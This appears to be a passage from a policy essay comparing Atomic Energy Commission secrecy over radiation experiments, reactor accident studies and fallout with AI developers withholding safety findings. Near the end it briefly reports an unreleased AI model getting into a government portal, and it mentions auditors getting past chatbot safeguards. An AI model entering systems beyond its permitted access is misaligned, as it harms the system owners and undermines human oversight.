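In 1994 President Clinton appointed a committee to investigate experiments in which government-funded researchers had exposed people to radiation, often without their knowledge. The committee also asked why officials had kept some of the experiments secret, and the reason was often something other than national security. In April 1947 an Atomic Energy Commission official wrote that documents about experiments on humans should be classified if they might have an "adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". Deseret News' *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994) reported this when the committee released the memo.

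*National Security and Governmental Prestige*, a chapter of the 1995 report by the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, found that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) told the public it limited secrecy to national security but privately withheld information because of concerns about public relations and legal liability. The rules themselves were sometimes secret. In 1947 the AEC's medical advisers required informed consent, but the AEC used the requirement in private to decide which secret experiments it could declassify. According to the committee's account on the Department of Energy's website, doctors had injected 17 patients with plutonium without meeting the new conditions, so the AEC kept those experiments secret to avoid a public reaction.

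Public relations and insurance officials, as well as AEC lawyers, reviewed medical research before its release. They did so until at least April 1949, according to notes to the same chapter by the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments. One insurance official worried in 1948 that a report "might arouse some claim consciousness" among former employees, though he did not object to its publication. In 1947 the AEC's acting medical adviser had proposed restricting every document that gave information on known public health hazards.

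The committee found that officials rarely classified the existence of radiation research on people after about 1950, and it accepted that some secrecy was justified. But when officials had no formal grounds to classify something, they sometimes asked researchers to keep it from the press. An AI company can similarly keep a finding from the public by leaving it out of its summary.

### The reactor study that nobody could read

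Nuclear power stations are the clearest parallel to consumer AI products, because they sold electricity to the public. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory produced WASH-740 for Congress, which was about to limit the nuclear industry's liability for accidents. WASH-740 estimated that a very bad accident could cause 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in damage. The Atomic Energy Commission published the study and said that such an accident was extremely unlikely, but admitted that nobody knew the exact probability.

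Wellock (2021), the historian of the agency that now regulates reactors, writes in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that opponents of nuclear power constantly quoted the figures. In 1964 Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC, asked for an update, presumably expecting lower figures. But reactors had grown larger, and the new figures were worse. Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* lists 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion in damage.

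The AEC hoped to put these figures in context with the probability of a major accident, but its estimates varied enormously. A contractor estimated one major accident in every 500 years of a reactor's operation. Another method put the chance at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion a year. If the country had 100 reactors and every major accident killed 45,000 people, which is very pessimistic, the contractor's estimate would imply 9,000 deaths a year. The higher end of the second range would imply about one death every 22 years. The AEC's staff found the estimates useless, and the AEC published nothing.

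The AEC had a real difficulty, because publishing the projected deaths without a probability would have frightened people and told them little. But it could have published the deaths along with both estimates and its reasons for distrusting them. It did not, and Congress renewed the industry's liability protection in 1965 without a public debate on the update.

The study was not classified, but the AEC refused to give it to anti-nuclear groups and then to Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska, to whom it offered a new study instead. The AEC finally released the original in 1973. Wellock credits a threatened lawsuit by Myron Cherry, a lawyer for anti-nuclear groups. The campaign group WISE credits a freedom of information request by the Union of Concerned Scientists, and says that the AEC had feared public opposition to new reactors. The two accounts may describe parts of the same effort.

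The replacement study proved more useful than expected. The AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to calculate the probability of accidents. Some officials saw the project mainly as public relations. James Ramey, an AEC commissioner who had resisted any estimate of deaths, said of it, "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it." Rasmussen's 1974 draft found that a serious accident would usually do limited harm, but put its probability at 1 in 17,000 a year for each reactor, nearly 60 times the 1 in a million that engineers had assumed. The main causes were small leaks and human error, which had received less attention than spectacular failures. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island began in much the same way.

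Critics attacked the published study for its flawed calculations and misleading comparisons, and the regulator partly disowned it in 1979. Engineers later recovered its best insights. Neither could have happened if the study had stayed secret. Pressure to publish had also pushed the AEC into research that corrected its own beliefs, and disclosure might benefit AI developers in the same way.

### What disclosure did to trust

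Congress abolished the AEC in 1974, not long after the update came out, and gave its regulatory work to a new agency. Disclosure was one reason, but the AEC had also both promoted and regulated nuclear power, a court had harshly criticised its environmental reviews, and critics had accused it of silencing a dissenting expert. Public support for nuclear power fell throughout the 1970s.

Fallout had already damaged the AEC's reputation. *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, from the same manual for people who classify documents, concludes that unnecessary secrecy about fallout probably contributed significantly to the AEC's loss of credibility.

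Later disclosures did not restore trust quickly. In late 1993 government auditors reported 13 deliberate, secret releases of radiation into the environment. Officials then searched their files and found far more. In the 1990s, people who lived downwind were still asking whether they had been told everything. In its reply to the committee, which the Department of Energy published, the Clinton administration accepted that misuse of secrecy feeds mistrust in government. It also changed rules that had kept documents secret for years too long.

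*Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (American Institute of Physics, 1995) quotes the panel's judgement that the radiation probably did less harm than the initial secrecy and the later failure to deal honestly with the public. That judgement can't apply to every case the panel examined, since it also found that several hundred uranium miners had died of lung cancer. It is more plausible for people who received small doses and spent decades wondering what officials were hiding.

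### AI and nuclear technology side by side

| | Nuclear weapons | Nuclear power | Consumer AI products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses it? | A few governments | Utilities, which sell electricity to the public | More than a billion people |
| Who owns it? | The state | Mostly private utilities in the US, under government licence | Private companies |
| Who is exposed? | Potentially everyone; people downwind of tests most of all | People near and downwind of a plant | Users, and anyone a user or an AI agent might harm |
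| Who else can find out the facts? | Other states; scientists who measure fallout | Engineers, universities and insurers | Anyone, for a product on sale; almost nobody, for an unreleased model |
| What oversight exists? | Congressional committees with access to secrets | A regulator that can refuse a licence | In the US, new state laws and voluntary tests; in the EU, an office with legal powers |
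| Who gains from silence? | Officials, the armed forces and contractors | Reactor makers and utilities; once also the AEC | The developer and its investors |
| How fast do decisions come? | Years for a new weapon | Years for a licence | Weeks or months between models |

The middle column covers power stations because defenders and critics of AI companies often compare chatbots only with bombs. Like a chatbot, a power station is a commercial product with a small chance of a very large accident.

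### Public debate

The public has much better evidence about AI products on sale than it ever had about individual weapons. Anyone can open a chatbot account, and government auditors used ordinary accounts to get past the safeguards of four chatbots. Journalists had no such way to test a warhead. Developers also publish safety reports of more than 100 pages, while nobody published anything similar about a new bomb.

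Outsiders could check nuclear fallout more easily than warheads because it left traces in children's teeth that officials couldn't hide. From 1958 scientists and volunteers in St Louis collected some 300,000 baby teeth to measure strontium-90, a radioactive element that builds up in teeth and bones, and found that levels had risen with testing. The findings helped a public campaign against the tests, and in 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere. A chatbot's ability to help with a biological weapon leaves no such trace until someone uses it. Outsiders can test for that ability only in released products, with the safeguards in place.

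Secrecy about weapons has also distorted an election campaign, according to *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*. In 1960 John F. Kennedy claimed that the Soviet Union had more missiles than the United States. Secret American flights had gathered evidence that it did not, but his opponent, Richard Nixon, could not reveal that evidence. Kennedy won the popular vote by less than 0.2 percentage points. Nobody can know whether releasing the evidence would have changed the result, but the government could largely have answered a question that voters were arguing over.

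No known AI finding has had such an effect. Still, voters in 1960 knew that Soviet missiles existed and were dangerous, and only lacked knowledge of how many there were. A company that hides a risk finding can leave voters unaware that there is anything to debate. Secrecy about AI therefore harms public debate less than secrecy about weapons when the danger shows up in a product that people can test, and more when only the company knows that the danger exists.

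### The legitimacy of regulation

The strongest argument that secrecy is worse for AI is that elected officials oversaw nuclear weapons, while AI companies answer to their owners. Presidents controlled the bomb, and the law required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy fully informed. An AI company also profits if a bad result stays hidden.

Nuclear companies could also be too optimistic about risk, but regulators could check their estimates. Around 1969 General Electric claimed that the chance of a reactor failing to shut itself down after a routine fault was less than 1 in 400 trillion. Experts in three countries put it between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser, called the company's figure "nonsense". He could challenge it because the company had to defend its design before the AEC would license a reactor. Brindle needs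 no licence, and no American federal official has a clear right to demand the calculations behind its threshold.

However, the AEC's conduct weakens the contrast. It left the worst accidents out of its environmental reviews because it judged their probability at about 1 in 100 million, and in 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency was still pressing it to explain why. The Joint Committee had asked for the accident study but never made the AEC publish it. Legislators with full access can be too close to an industry to challenge it. The conduct of AEC insurance officials also shows that a public body may hide things to avoid paying compensation, even though it has no shareholders.

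Private ownership has one advantage for the public, which is that the families of people harmed by a chatbot can sue its maker and demand internal documents, whereas legal immunity protected the government from the fallout lawsuits. But government files often survive. The 1995 committee could read memos from 1947 because officials had kept them, although it complained about gaps. California requires AI developers to keep the full text of a redacted safety document for only five years, so a later inquiry might find much less.

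Secrecy therefore harms the legitimacy of AI rules more than that of weapons rules as long as nobody outside the company has a right to see the full results. Where a regulator has that right, as in the European Union, the case is closer to nuclear power, and the regulator's independence from the industry matters more.

### Consent

Secrecy about fallout took away people's chance to protect themselves. Parents who knew when a test was coming could have kept their children indoors and avoided fresh milk for a few weeks. Disclosing Brindle's finding about unsafe medicine doses would give users a similar chance, but disclosing its laboratory trial would not. The AEC's silence was probably worse than anything AI companies are known to have done, judged by the physical harm a simple warning could have prevented. The plutonium injections were worse still, because doctors gave them to individual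 patients without their consent.

Chatbots endanger people who have never used one, as critics of AI companies point out, but so did nuclear testing, whose fallout reached 46 states, as well as countries with no say in American elections. The two differ in who can cause the harm. Only a handful of governments could test a bomb, and they could agree to stop, whereas any of a billion users might misuse a chatbot. Once the evidence on fallout was out, elected governments could act for their citizens. They would find it harder to do so for AI, because a treaty would also have to bind companies and, in effect, their customers.

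Delay also does more harm with AI. The accident study came out eight years late, but its findings still mattered to the people living near reactors, because reactors run for decades. A finding about a chatbot may be out of date within a year.

### When the contrast would disappear

The claim that secrecy harms democracy less for AI than for weapons holds for products on sale, as long as outsiders may test them and developers publish scores and methods. Those conditions could change, and the claim fails for the unreleased models that companies increasingly rely on. An unreleased OpenAI model got into an Australian government portal, though no member of the public had used it.

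The argument that secrecy harms democracy more for AI than for weapons depends mainly on nobody having a right to check the AI findings. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, which should narrow the gap between the two cases if the auditors are independent and the public summaries contain real findings. The contrast is overstated for fallout and reactors, where citizens faced much the same problem of hidden risk findings, but not for bomb designs, which voters did not need to know.

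Governments could also combine the two kinds of secrecy. Executive Order 14409 has already created a classified benchmark for AI models' cyber abilities. If Congress applied the "born classified" rule to dangerous AI capabilities, Brindle's laboratory trial would become secret as soon as it ended. The work of a researcher who found the same danger with an ordinary account might also become secret, and she could be prosecuted for publishing it. The public would then have almost no lawful way to learn from outsiders how dangerous a commercial product was.
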